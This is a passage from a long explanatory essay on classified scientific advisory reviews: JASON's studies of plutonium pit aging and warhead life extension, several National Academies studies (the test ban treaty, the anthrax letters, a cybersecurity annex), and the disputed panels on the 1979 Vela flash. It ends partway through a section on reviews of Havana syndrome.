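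The evidence also had a gap, because the oldest artificially aged samples were equivalent to about 65 years, so a figure of 100 years relied on extrapolation. JASON acknowledged this and asked for samples with damage equivalent to a century or more. It also wanted better measurements of strength under implosion conditions and further peer review of the lifetimes for several weapon types. It said that the chemical explosives and other parts needed attention too.

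JASON's answer to Congress greatly reduced the pressure to resume large-scale pit production, according to Scientific American. The American Physical Society noted that it also weakened the case for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a proposed new design with larger margins. The government gave up that project around 2008. By then, von Hippel wrote, most of the weapons establishment had concluded that it understood the old designs well enough.

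### The letter of 2019 and the study of 2026

In 2018 the NNSA adopted a plan to make 80 pits a year at two sites. A Senate committee wanted JASON to study pit aging again, but the job was too large for one summer. The NNSA, JASON and the committee's staff agreed that JASON would write a short letter first, then do a full study if it seemed necessary.

In the letter, which NNSA (2020) sent to Congress, JASON reported no impending problem and did not withdraw or replace the earlier 100-year figure, but in effect advised readers to trust it less. Experiments since 2006 had found measurable changes in aged plutonium, and JASON worried that the computer models might be outside the range where anyone had shown them to work. JASON said that the laboratories had not given aging research enough priority over the previous decade and still needed to determine how long aging would take to degrade a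 primary unacceptably.

In the letter, JASON also urged the government to rebuild pit production "as expeditiously as possible". Even if all went well, it wrote, the arsenal would contain some 80-year-old pits by the time the factories caught up. That is a sensible argument for rebuilding production as a precaution, but it was not a finding that the pits were wearing out. The NNSA's wording may also have influenced the recommendation. The agency asked what else would be prudent "in addition to re-establishing a pit manufacturing capability", which assumed that the factories would be built. Liang (2026) reported in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* that the NNSA later relied on the letter to help justify its plans.

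JASON did the full study only after Congress ordered it in a spending law for 2024. JASON finished it in March 2026, and on 7 August the NNSA published a two-page summary and withheld the rest. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) says that effects of age began to appear in tests after 2010, but the plutonium seems to be "aging slowly" and present performance is not in question. JASON expects updated assessments for each weapon by fiscal year 2030. It warns that statistical analyses of old data from tests not designed to detect aging are "difficult, and risky" and need rigorous outside review.

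Both sides of the pit dispute can cite the summary. It recommends building production capacity that "may be needed" in case of future trouble, which is milder than the 2019 letter. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which opposes the new factories, puts the average pit at about 43 years old in *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* and interprets the study as evidence of little or no change since 2006. That goes too far, since the summary gives no lifetime, but the evidence of the past 20 years fits the 2006 verdict reasonably well. The larger failure was in the follow-up, because JASON asked for more work on aging in 2006 and was still asking for it in 2019.

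### Old warheads or new designs

The third review concerned the whole warhead. Engineers had been extending the lives of old weapons by replacing worn parts with nearly identical ones, and each replacement moved a weapon a little further from the version the laboratories had tested. Kristensen and Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists wrote that the NNSA, the laboratories, Defense Secretary Robert Gates and the military command in charge of nuclear forces had claimed that some or all of the weapons would need replacing to keep the arsenal reliable. Collina reported in *Scientists See Stockpile Lasting for Decades* that Gates had said in September 2009 that the country would probably need new designs "in one or two cases".

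A House subcommittee requested JASON's *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP)* (2009), for which JASON saw classified design information. The study compared three approaches: refurbishing a warhead with near-copies of its parts, reusing nuclear parts from other warheads, and replacing parts with modern designs. It found "no evidence" that accumulated changes had made it riskier to certify the weapons. It concluded that methods already in use could extend their lives "for decades, with no anticipated loss in confidence". The summary is no more precise than "decades" and gives no margins and no lifetimes for particular weapons, so readers learned much less than they had about pits.

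JASON was more worried about the people and inspections behind the weapons. It said the program that takes weapons apart to look for defects was becoming inadequate, and that unstable funding and poor working conditions threatened the laboratories' expertise. Some proposed features to prevent accidents and theft needed more research. Features inside the nuclear package of a missile warhead would require reused or new parts, and certifying some of those options would require a better understanding of boosting.

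On the day the summary came out, the NNSA endorsed JASON's recommendations but said that some findings gave a different impression without the full classified report. Representative Michael Turner, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had joined its chairman in calling the recommendations a sound technical basis for policy. In December Turner asked the three laboratory directors for their views, and in March 2010 he released their replies. Livermore's director wrote that, without the classified discussion, JASON's findings understated the challenges and risks. Lugo's *Lab Chiefs Question JASON Study Summary* reports that the director of Los Alamos agreed with the report in general but thought that people had misinterpreted parts of it.

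These objections are almost impossible for an outsider to judge, because anyone who has read the secret report can say that it is more pessimistic than the summary, and the public cannot check. According to congressional staff whom Collina cited, the NNSA had in mind undiscovered faults that better inspections might reveal. The possibility of such faults is a fair reason for caution about the future, but it could be raised against any favorable verdict.

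Sandia's objection was more specific and, on the public evidence, the best. Hunter (2010), the laboratory's director, complained that JASON had concentrated on the nuclear package but worded its findings as if they covered the entire warhead. JASON's summary defines "warhead" to include the non-nuclear parts. Electronics become obsolete and wear out in ways that plutonium does not, and Hunter did not believe that the arsenal could last for decades without modern replacements for its electronics. Hunter also noticed that the military had relaxed some requirements to fit what the weapons could do. JASON had disclosed this and attributed it to a better understanding of the original designs, but the relaxed requirements still make its finding of "no increased risk to certification" less impressive.

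The laboratories stood to gain work from new warhead designs. Los Alamos Study Group's *Labs Strike Back at Efforts to Halt Nuclear Warhead Innovation* (2010) accused the directors of mixing policy preferences with technical judgments to protect their budgets. But the Arms Control Association's *National Lab Directors Respond to JASON Report* pointed out that the directors did not say in their letters that the country needed new designs or had to resume testing. All three directors agreed with JASON that funding was unstable and inspections were weak.

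Government policy moved toward JASON's position in April 2010, when the Obama administration announced a strong preference for refurbished or reused nuclear parts and required the president's approval to replace parts instead. Ten former laboratory directors protested that this would stifle their successors. Roy Schwitters, who had led the JASON study, publicly disagreed with them at a Senate hearing in July. The serving director of Livermore shared the former directors' concerns but called the policy "workable" (Kramer, 2010, *Lab directors assure Congress that warhead program will work*). By then the administration had also requested nearly 10% more money for the weapons program, which may have made the policy easier to accept.

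Later evidence is thinner here than for plutonium. In 2018 officials decided to replace one type of missile warhead with a variant of an existing design whose explosives are less likely to go off in an accident. JASON had kept this kind of safety case separate from reliability. The 2026 study supports JASON's confidence in the pits but has no bearing on Hunter's point about everything else.

### Vietnam and the hafnium bomb

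Outsiders could read a summary of each of the three laboratory reviews and see what the government did next, but JASON's 1966 study of tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam stayed secret for more than 35 years. The physicists Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg and two co-authors concluded that using such weapons would bring no decisive military advantage and would be disastrous for American forces if the enemy replied in kind. The United States did not use them, but it had many other reasons not to, and whether the study made any difference is disputed. The Nautilus Institute credits two other JASON studies from the same year, on bombing supply lines and on an electronic barrier, with a major effect on Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's view of the war, but makes no such claim for the nuclear study.

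In 1999 a team in Texas reported that X-rays from a dental machine could make an energy-rich form of the metal hafnium release its energy early, which raised hopes of an explosive far stronger than TNT. JASON thought the claim was implausible. DARPA, the sponsor, heard these doubts but funded work on it anyway. Physicists at national laboratories repeated the experiment with much more intense X-rays and saw no effect.

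## Classified studies by the National Academies

An agency can suppress a JASON report more easily than one from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The Academies advise the government under a law that requires them to publish something from nearly every study, even if the full report is secret. What they publish has ranged from almost all of a committee's findings to about a page containing no findings.

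The three academies share a staff and a set of rules. Until 2015 they did most of this work under the name of the National Research Council, their operating arm.

### How a secret study runs

The sponsor chooses the subject, then agrees with the Academies' staff on the study's length, its cost, and a statement of task, which sets the questions. A governing committee inside the Academies has to approve all of this. According to the National Academy of Engineering, the committee often changes the task and occasionally turns a study down.

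The president of the National Academy of Sciences then picks the members, who are unpaid. The sponsor, outside colleagues, and the Academies' members and staff suggest candidates. *Federal Research* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes the checks that follow. Each candidate lists affiliations, financial interests, research funding, government service and public statements on the topic. The members discuss these in private at their first meeting. Someone with a conflict of interest may have to leave, unless the Academies decide that the conflict is unavoidable and say so publicly. That exception matters more in classified studies, where many of the people who understand the evidence have worked for the agency that owns it.

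Members of a classified study also need clearances. *OSEC Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide from the National Academies' security office, explains that a clearance ends when the contract ends, the member stops working on the study, or the sponsoring agency revokes it. A member who has second thoughts two years later usually cannot go back to the evidence.

The National Academies' *Derivative Classification and Marking Training* (2022) requires every note, draft and reviewer's comment to carry the correct classification marking from the moment someone creates it. Members write in special notebooks that stay in the secure area. By default, they may not take even unclassified notes during a classified session, because they could lose their clearance if they mark something incorrectly.

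The training also shows why a public summary is hard to write. In its example, the length of a course is Secret, so a sentence that gives only the length of the first half is Secret too, since a reader could double it. Several harmless facts can also become secret when combined in one document. A committee that wants to publish its reasoning must therefore consider what a clever reader could infer from each sentence, as well as what the sentence says.

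Outside experts review the finished draft, and they need clearances if the draft is classified. The committee sees their comments without names, and one or two independent arbiters check that the committee has addressed the comments. The National Academies publish the reviewers' names with the report but never publish their comments. They don't let a sponsor see any findings until the review is over.

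Sponsors get no chance to suggest changes to a report. But a classified report must also pass a government security review, so officials read the whole text before the public sees any of it and can require the committee to remove passages. They are supposed to remove secrets and leave criticism alone, but an outsider has no good way to tell whether they did.

### What the law makes the Academies publish

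For 25 years the Academies believed that the Federal Advisory Committee Act did not apply to them. A federal appeals court ruled in early 1997 that it did. The Academies went to Congress, which exempted their committees that December and wrote lighter rules for them.

The Academies' main complaint was that the act would threaten their independence. It would have required every committee meeting to be attended by a federal official who could end the meeting, and the Academies feared that sponsors would press members to change drafts. They also argued that scientists would speak less freely, or refuse to serve, if the public could watch them deliberate. GAO auditors asked 12 current and former members about this. Three said they probably would not serve under those conditions, and six said it would depend on the topic. This is weak evidence because the Academies helped choose the 12.

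The lighter rules are in U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*. A federal agency may not use a committee's advice if the agency managed or controlled the committee, or if the Academies failed to publish:

- the members' names and short biographies, with a chance for the public to comment
- notice of open meetings, and the papers that outsiders presented to the committee
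- a brief summary of each closed meeting that was not for gathering data, including who attended and what they discussed
- the final report
- the names of the main outside reviewers.

The Academies may close meetings and withhold papers, meeting summaries and the report itself to avoid disclosing anything that the Freedom of Information Act exempts. The exemptions cover classified information, trade secrets and internal advice to officials. The Academies may not withhold the names of members and reviewers on these grounds. If they withhold a report, they must publish an abbreviated version without the exempt material.

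This improves on JASON's terms because readers at least learn that a study took place, what question it addressed and who conducted it. The Academies also decide themselves whether an exemption applies, although they can't overrule the government on what is classified. The weak point is that the law doesn't specify how much the abbreviated version must contain.

The public has rarely used its right to comment on committee members. In the first six months of the new rules, the Academies had 331 active committees and received 13 comments about who should sit on them. Three of these criticized particular people, one of whom the Academies later dropped from consideration.

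### The test ban study of 2002

After the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, the Clinton administration asked John Shalikashvili, a retired general, to examine the technical doubts about it, and in April 2000 he asked the Academies for help. In *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), a National Academy of Sciences committee examined the reliability of American weapons, the chance of catching a secret test, and what a country could gain by cheating. The committee did not judge whether the treaty was good for the United States.

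John Holdren, who worked on science and public policy at Harvard, chaired the committee of 11. Its members included a retired admiral, a seismologist, former directors of Los Alamos and Sandia, and Seymour Sack, a weapons designer at Livermore. Albert Narath had run Sandia during the 1993 bargaining over an end to testing. Richard Garwin had helped write JASON's 1995 study of small tests. Spurgeon Keeny was a retired president of the Arms Control Association, which campaigned for the treaty.

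The reviewers held more mixed views of the treaty than this group, which a critic could call friendly to it. They included James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary who had argued against ratification in 1999, and Sidney Drell, who had chaired the JASON study. The Academies warn that reviewers do not endorse a report, so Schlesinger's inclusion shows only that a prominent opponent had the chance to find mistakes.

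The committee members had extensive access to secret reports and held every meeting but the first in secret session. They started on 1 July 2000 and agreed on a draft that December. The draft then went through a security review by several agencies, the Academies' own review, and a second security review of the changes, which ended in June 2002. Physics Today's *NAS Finds No Flaws in Nuclear Treaty* (2002) gives the writing time as two years, which includes about 18 months of review.

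The National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that the main technical concerns about the treaty were "all manageable". It judged that the country could keep its weapons reliable without tests if it kept good scientists and inspected the weapons closely. In assessing the risk of cheating, the committee concentrated on underground tests, which are the easiest to hide and the most useful to a weapons designer. Seismometers are the best way to detect these tests. The committee found that the planned international network could detect and identify an ordinary test in hard rock as small as about 100 tons of TNT across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America.

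A country trying to cheat might set off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock (specialists call this decoupling), or hide it among the blasts at a mine. The committee found that even then, nobody could be confident of hiding an explosion larger than 1 or 2 kilotons (a kiloton equals 1,000 tons of TNT). The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) revisited this finding a decade later.

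### The update of 2012

The Obama administration wanted the Senate to reconsider the treaty and asked for an update. Ellen Williams, then at the oil company BP, chaired the nine-member committee. Five specialists in earthquake detection supplied a separate analysis. The committee read intelligence reports, including the 2010 National Intelligence Estimate on the treaty, which gives the joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies.

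The study produced two complete reports, one classified and one public, rather than a public report with a classified annex. According to the National Research Council, the findings and recommendations are identical in both, except in a few cases where the public report paraphrases a classified passage. That statement helps outsiders judge how closely the public report matches the classified one. Readers had no similar statement about JASON's warhead summary when Livermore's director disputed it.

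The National Research Council gave these limits for the international network and other open sources:

| Kind of test | What the committee found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary underground test, anywhere | Detectable well below 1 kiloton |
| Muffled underground test in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America | Must stay below 1 kiloton to keep the chance of detection to 10% |
| Muffled test, or one hidden among mine blasts, anywhere | Believable only below a few kilotons, and at most a few hundred tons in well-monitored places |
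| Underwater test | Detectable at 10 tons or less worldwide, and below 1 ton in most of the oceans |
| Test site that inspectors visit | Likely to show evidence above about 100 tons, if they know where to look and nobody obstructs them |

The committee defined detection as a 90% chance of recording the explosion at enough stations to locate it. Besides producing seismic waves, a test can leak radioactive xenon gas. The National Research Council estimated that at least half of all tests near 1 kiloton or larger might leak enough for distant stations to pick up, even when experienced testers carried them out.

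Cheating below these limits would still be possible, so the committee considered what a country could gain from it. A country with enough plutonium or enriched uranium could build a simple fission bomb without any test. Russia and China could use small hidden tests to modernize parts of their arsenals, but developing a new type of strategic weapon outside their past experience would take several tests of more than a kiloton, which the United States would probably detect. The committee did not think that the United States would need to resume testing in response to any of the likely cases.

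Outsiders can check the detection limits much better than the judgment about what a small test would teach a weapons designer. The limits come largely from open data, which seismologists anywhere can analyze. In 2006 the unfinished network recorded North Korea's first test, which was probably smaller than a kiloton. This supported the 2002 findings, although North Korea announced the test and made no known effort to muffle it. American spy systems do better than the open network, but the committee could not say publicly how much better. The judgment about what a designer would learn depends heavily on secret design knowledge, so the public mostly has to trust the committee on it.

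### Who believed the test ban studies

Supporters of the treaty welcomed both reports. The Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* praised the first and pointed to three former directors of nuclear weapons laboratories on the panel, though one of them had run Oak Ridge, which doesn't design weapons. The association's retired president had helped write the first report, so the association's approval shows little about how skeptics saw it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) praised the second.

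The government did not act on either report. The 2002 report came out on 31 July under George W. Bush, who opposed the treaty, and Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Scientific Panel Defends CTBT* did not expect it to change the administration's position. Bush never asked the Senate to reconsider the treaty, as Pierce Corden recounted in a newsletter for physicists. Obama said in 2009 that he intended to, but the Senate has not voted on it again.

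Opponents could reject the treaty without disputing the science. Spring and Dodge (2013) wrote *International Monitoring System as a Nuclear Test Verification Tool* for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. They argued that supporters had wrongly predicted that nobody would build the international network unless the treaty was ratified, and counted 314 facilities that already existed or were under construction. The Academies' committee had advised the United States to support the network with or without the treaty.

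The narrow question probably protected the committee's credibility by keeping its members out of a policy argument, but it also limited their influence. A senator could accept every finding and still vote no, arguing that other countries would cheat in small ways or that the United States should keep its options open.

### The science of the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators, killing five people and sickening 17 others. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors filed charges, so no defense lawyer cross-examined the government's scientists. The FBI instead asked the Academies to review the science, but not to judge Ivins's guilt.

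The central evidence was genetic. Scientists grew spores from the letters and found that a few colonies looked different from the rest. They traced the differences to mutations and developed tests for four of those mutations. The FBI then collected 1,070 samples of the same strain, Ames, from laboratories. Eight samples contained all four mutations, and the FBI traced all eight to a single flask, RMR-1029, which Ivins kept. The Justice Department treated this as proof that the spores in the letters descended from those in the flask.

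The committee, led by the chemical engineer Alice Gast, published its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation of the 2001 Anthrax Letters* in February 2011. It agreed that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source, but concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The same mutations might have appeared independently in another large culture, and the FBI had not explored that possibility thoroughly. The sampling was also imperfect, because laboratories chose what to send and had imprecise instructions. The tests sometimes missed a mutation in material from the flask itself, so a negative result did not fully rule out another sample.

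Even if the flask was the source, someone had to grow its contents at least once more to make the spores in the letters, and the genetic tests can't show who did that.

The committee reviewed unclassified evidence, and the limits of doing so became clear late in the study. The committee had finished its report and reviewers had approved it when the FBI read it in autumn 2010 and asked for a delay. The bureau then gave the committee hundreds of pages it had not seen. The members met FBI and Justice Department officials in January 2011 and revised their report. They also learned that investigators had taken samples at an undisclosed overseas site to look for signs of a terrorist anthrax program, and that some tests had given inconsistent hints of the Ames strain. Much of that information was classified, and the committee recommended that it be reviewed.

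The sponsor produced new evidence only after reading the committee's unwelcome verdict, so it had either organized its files badly or held something back. Nothing public shows which. The committee had spent more than a year without knowing that relevant material existed. Cleared members could have read the overseas results, but they would still have had to know to ask for them.

The FBI answered that science was only part of the case and that the investigation as a whole had identified Ivins. That is a fair reply to the committee's main conclusion, but it does not support the Justice Department's stronger claims about the flask. In December 2014 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, reported on the same genetic tests. It found that the tests had generally performed as intended, but that the FBI had no overall plan for validating them and had not established how readily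 such mutations arise. The FBI agreed with its recommendation to develop better standards. Two outside bodies had now found much the same gap, which is good support for the committee's verdict. That support does not extend to the overseas results, because no public review of them has appeared.

### A secret report with no public findings

A study of cybersecurity research shows how little an abbreviated version can contain. Federal officials who coordinate research on hacking and defense wanted to know which basic questions scientists should work on. CPS-VO's *National Research Council Study of Cybersecurity Science*, on a website for security researchers, describes the original plan for a high-level roadmap covering both open and secret research. The committee published a full report based only on public information and then wrote a classified annex.

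The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which helped pay for the study, decided that the whole annex was classified. The public version, the National Academies' *Additional Observations on Foundational Cybersecurity Research* (2017), is about a page long. It gives the statement of task and says that officials from three agencies, including the NSA, and people from two companies briefed the committee in May 2017. It also says that some members could not take part in this phase because of scheduling.

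The page contains no findings from the annex. A reader can't tell how many recommendations the annex makes, whether the secret research looked better or worse than the open research, or whether the annex contradicts the public report. The page says that the annex does not repeat the earlier report's main points, which shows only that it contains something else.

The Academies appear to have met their legal duty in full, so the law can't explain why readers learned much more about the test ban than about cybersecurity research. Some of the difference must come from the subject. Much of the science of detecting explosions is public, while a list of gaps in secret cyber research might help an enemy. But the sponsors of the test ban studies also wanted something they could show the Senate, and no one seems to have needed a public assessment of cybersecurity research.

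### Time, money and federal sponsors

An ordinary Academies study usually takes 6 to 18 months, including about 10 weeks for outside review, according to the GAO. Classified studies can take much longer. The first test ban study took 25 months from its start to publication. The second took about two and a half years, including roughly a year of security review. An AI developer may release several models in that time.

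In fiscal year 1997 the government paid the Academies about $145 million for some 300 committee projects, or a little under $500,000 each. This average is crude because many projects ran for more than a year, and prices have roughly doubled since 1997. The anthrax review cost more, with the FBI having paid nearly $880,000 before the late documents led to an extension.

The Academies depend heavily on federal money, which made up 85% of their funding in 1997. In 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, federal agencies canceled many contracts with the Academies, which laid off staff and reorganized. The Academies entered 2026 smaller and with less reason to expect steady government work.

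The National Academies can study a subject even if an administration would rather they didn't. In September 2025, they published a self-funded review of the harm from greenhouse gases while the Environmental Protection Agency was preparing to withdraw its own finding on the subject. They could not do the same with classified evidence, however much private money they raised, because their members would have no clearances without a government contract.

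## Panels that disagreed about the Vela flash and the illnesses of diplomats

Most of the panels described so far gave the public a single verdict. In two disputes, however, several groups with access to secret evidence studied the same question and reached different conclusions. The first dispute was about whether an American satellite had detected a secret nuclear test in 1979. The second, about what has sickened American diplomats and intelligence officers since 2016, was still going on in 2026.

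### Two pulses of light

The satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash at 00:53 GMT on 22 September 1979. The United States used Vela satellites to watch for nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, which a 1963 treaty had banned. The light seemed to come from somewhere in a region about 3,000 miles across that included the southern tip of Africa and parts of the South Atlantic, the Indian Ocean and Antarctica. If it was a nuclear test, the main suspects were South Africa and Israel, separately or together.

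A nuclear explosion in air flashes twice. The light brightens as the fireball grows, then dims as the shock wave at its edge cools while still hiding the much hotter gas inside. Once the shock wave becomes transparent, light from the interior escapes in a second pulse. Wright and De Geer explained in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2017) that the second pulse lasts about 100 times as long as the first and carries 99% of the energy. Natural events might match the brightness of the two pulses or their timing, but not both. The timing also indicates the size of the explosion. The 1979 flash was dimmest after 5 milliseconds and peaked again after 53, which fits a yield of about 1 to 2 kilotons.

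Vela satellites had recorded double flashes 41 times before, and each time other data confirmed a nuclear explosion, according to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006), a collection of declassified studies. After this flash, aircraft searched for radioactive debris and found none. The satellite, Vela 6911, was also more than two years past its design life, and its two light sensors gave conflicting readings of the second pulse.

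### The White House panel

The CIA first showed the data to three scientists with long government experience. One was Richard Garwin, who later worked on JASON's study of small tests and on the first Academies report on the test ban. On 10 October the three found the signal consistent with a nuclear explosion, although the two sensors' readings agreed less well than usual. About a week later, Garwin wrote that he would bet 2 to 1 on a bomb. He also proposed that a larger group of skeptical experts check whether ordinary events could have combined to produce a similar signal (Burr and Cohen, 2016, *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*).

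President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, soon appointed a panel of eight outside scientists. Its chairman was Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at MIT who had once run the Pentagon's research agency. Garwin joined, along with three of the four skeptics he had suggested. Under its charter, published by the National Security Archive as *Nuclear Explosion Panel*, the panel was to consider whether a nuclear explosion had occurred. Its members were to examine possible natural causes, a possible fault in the satellite, and any secret or open data that might support the signal. The charter did not specifically direct them to work out how well a bomb would fit the readings.

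The panel met three times and heard from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Naval Research Laboratory and others. It leaned toward a bomb at first, and the physicist Richard Muller, its youngest member, later recalled that everyone believed the flash was a bomb after the first briefings. The catalogue entry for a British diplomatic note, *Pages 124-126 from FCO 105259* (2023), describes a panel of eminent scientists, apparently this one, that could not exclude a natural cause but considered an explosion more likely.

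The members changed their minds because the two sensors' readings didn't match. The sensors were about 30 centimeters apart and 110,000 kilometers from the Earth, so light from the Earth should have reached both in the same way. One was more sensitive, but each reading on it should always have corresponded to one particular reading on the other. For example, if the first sensor reads 20 and the second reads 10 as a flash brightens, the second should read 10 again when the flash fades and the first returns to 20.

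The panel compared the two sensors' readings from 22 September with those from 12 earlier explosions. The first pulse fitted the earlier pattern, but the second did not. That suggested a source close to the satellite, because the two sensors had slightly different views of anything nearby. The panel thought a tiny meteoroid might have hit the satellite and knocked loose particles that reflected sunlight into the sensors. The Vela satellites had recorded about a hundred other unexplained signals, which specialists called the zoo, and the panel suspected the September flash was another.

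People who believed the flash was a bomb pointed to other odd events that night, such as a ripple in the upper atmosphere that scientists had detected at the Arecibo observatory in Puerto Rico. 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015) quotes the panel's answer that a search around any randomly chosen time would have turned up supporting data of similar quality. This was a fair warning about searching the records of many noisy instruments, but it has less force against evidence that specialists can tie to a particular place and kind of explosion.

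In May 1980 the panel concluded that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion" and said it could not calculate the odds. Members described their confidence very differently. One told a journalist at the time that the group had moved from 4-to-1 odds in favor of a bomb to 4-to-1 odds against. Muller said at a conference in 2019 that the members had really put the chance of a bomb at "zero" and had chosen softer language out of politeness. At the same conference, Jerry Mullins, a former analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory, recalled Ruina saying in 1985 that the panel had thought both the meteoroid and the bomb unlikely. Cohen and Burr's *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery* reports these exchanges. The verdict's "probably" could thus mean anything from a one-in-five chance of a bomb to no chance at all.

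### What the government's specialists thought

Most of the government's specialists disagreed with the panel. Henry Horak at Los Alamos found strong evidence of a nuclear explosion, and G. H. Mauth at Sandia found the signal fully consistent with a small one. The Mission Research Corporation, a contractor for the Air Force center that detects nuclear tests, considered a bomb much more likely than anything else. Many of these people worked on detecting nuclear tests every day, while Garwin said that none of the three scientists the CIA consulted had really specialized in it.

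But some of the contrary findings carry less weight than others. A joint study by the intelligence agencies in December 1979 treated the flash as a nuclear explosion because the National Security Council had asked the agencies to assume it was one. The DIA put the chance that a single meteoroid had caused the signal at less than one in 100 billion, based on calculations from a rushed study by SRI International, a research company. The panel had instead proposed a cloud of debris, which nobody had modeled.

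The CIA director's Nuclear Intelligence Panel also reviewed the data in February 1980. Its chairman, Donald Kerr, reportedly said, "we had no doubt it was a bomb". The government blacked out all of the panel's facts and discussion before releasing its report, so outsiders can learn which side the panel took but can't judge its reasoning.

Some of the disagreement came from different evidence. Alan Berman, who was research director of the Naval Research Laboratory at the time of the flash, recalled in *The VELA Incident* (Berman, 2019) that Press called him to the White House and told him about the event. The laboratory studied recordings from underwater microphones and found sounds that, according to a DIA official, only nuclear explosions at sea produce. It traced them to shallow water near the Prince Edward Islands, south of South Africa. Berman briefed the Ruina panel on this work, but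 the laboratory didn't finish its 300-page report until June 1980, after the panel had given its verdict. Garwin said in 2019 that he would have loved to have the data.

Evidence from sheep came later still. Scientists who routinely tested the thyroid glands of slaughtered sheep for radioactivity found iodine-131, a short-lived product of nuclear fission, in animals killed near Melbourne in the autumn of 1979. The sheep had grazed where rain fell on 26 and 27 September. White House staff reported the finding to Carter's national security adviser in December 1980, when the DIA still planned to check whether a nearby factory could have been the source.

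The Ruina panel met again that month and wrote a second report, about as long as the first. According to Muller, it covered the underwater sounds and the sheep. The government has not released it, so outsiders know only how the panel reasoned before it had the best evidence for a bomb.

### Whether the verdict was a whitewash

Jack Varona, a senior DIA official, called the panel's report a "whitewash, due to political considerations". Carter had brokered a peace treaty between Israel and Egypt six months before the flash, and a confirmed Israeli test could have forced him to consider sanctions against Israel. Leonard Weiss, a Senate aide at the time, argued in an essay, republished by Fairewinds as *Flash from the past*, that the administration had engaged in a cover-up to avoid a difficult decision.

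The panel's conclusion was useful to the administration. In January 1980, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance sent the interim finding to the embassy in South Africa, with instructions to resume talks on that country's nuclear program. The next month, Carter wrote in his diary that there was "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb. The administration went on relying on the panel even though the president seems to have doubted its conclusion.

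No published document shows anyone telling the panel what to find, and Muller called the idea of political pressure laughable. Ruina also gave officials information pointing to Israeli involvement, which came from an Israeli missile engineer visiting MIT. He would have been unlikely to do this if he were part of a cover-up. The officials dismissed the information as speculative.

John Despres, who had worked on nuclear proliferation for the CIA, gave a more convincing explanation. He said the White House would have needed much stronger proof before it acted against either country, so doubt was convenient and nobody had to apply pressure. How the panel understood its task probably mattered too. Mullins remembered Ruina saying that his job was to see whether anything other than a nuclear explosion could explain the signal. Muller objected that this "glib statement" did not reflect the other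 members' views. But scientists who look for a non-nuclear explanation can honestly report that they found one, and officials can then present this as a finding that there was probably no bomb.

### What the declassified papers changed

Several secret studies had been released by 2006, so outsiders could check the panel's argument in detail. Wright and De Geer found a serious omission in the panel's public report, which did not mention a memory fault in Vela 6911. Because of the fault, the satellite had lost the second half of every recording it made of a nuclear test from July 1972 to March 1978. The disputed part of the 1979 signal fell in that half. For seven years before the flash, the satellite had not made a complete recording of a confirmed explosion with both sensors. The panel had compared the signal with explosions recorded when the satellite was much younger.

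They also had a possible explanation for the mismatch. The satellite's electronics normally canceled out background light, such as sunlight reflected from the Earth, but stopped doing so once a flash triggered the sensors. Stray light could then enter the recording as the satellite turned. In recordings of earlier explosions, this usually began after about 100 milliseconds, and the panel cut off those recordings where it began. In tests after September 1979, the stray light sometimes appeared after only 10 or 20 milliseconds, and in one case after 2. If it appeared that early on 22 September, it could have distorted the second pulse of a real explosion.

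Their analysis counted against the meteoroid theory. Solar panels covered most of Vela 6911, and most of the debris from an impact on a panel would fly straight out from its surface, away from the sensors' view. The 1979 signal also didn't look much like the signals in the zoo. It lasted 380 thousandths of a second, while none of the others lasted more than about 300. None of the others showed two pulses with the timing and brightness of a nuclear explosion on both sensors.

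The two scientists' case for a bomb also has gaps. Stray light could have caused the mismatch, but the records don't prove that it did. The first pulse also rose more slowly than in a comparable French test. A bomb surrounded by about 8 metric tons of material, perhaps on a barge, would fit better, although the effect of a real barge on the flash is uncertain. The scientists conceded that they could not completely rule out an unusual zoo event.

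In a companion article, De Geer and Wright (2018) examined the underwater sounds and the iodine in the sheep. They calculated that the iodine was consistent with fallout from a small test in the southern Indian Ocean. The sounds are potentially the most specific evidence of all, but the Navy's data were secret and still are, so De Geer and Wright had to rely on declassified letters and reports that describe the Navy's findings.

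Taken together, the later work makes a nuclear test the more likely explanation, and the Ruina panel's verdict has held up poorly. But the dispute isn't settled. At the 2019 conference, a former State Department official asked whether anyone in the room knew anything that could settle it, and nobody did.

A careful reader of the panel's public report in 1980 could have seen that the verdict depended heavily on one mismatch and an untested idea about debris, but could not have known about the memory fault. The panel published enough of its reasoning for later scientists to find the weak points. The Nuclear Intelligence Panel may well have been right, but outsiders can't learn from its report because it is blacked out.

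### Five reviews of the diplomats' illnesses

In late 2016, American diplomats in Havana began reporting vertigo, severe headaches and other symptoms that resembled those of a head injury. Some said the symptoms had started with a strange noise. Officials in other countries later reported similar episodes, which the press called Havana syndrome and the government calls anomalous health incidents. Many victims believe that Russia attacked them with some kind of energy beam.

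JASON and the National Academies studied the diplomats' illnesses for the State Department. The intelligence agencies then convened a panel of experts with access to secret material, and the agencies' own analysts later wrote two assessments.

| Review | Question | Evidence | Verdict and stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
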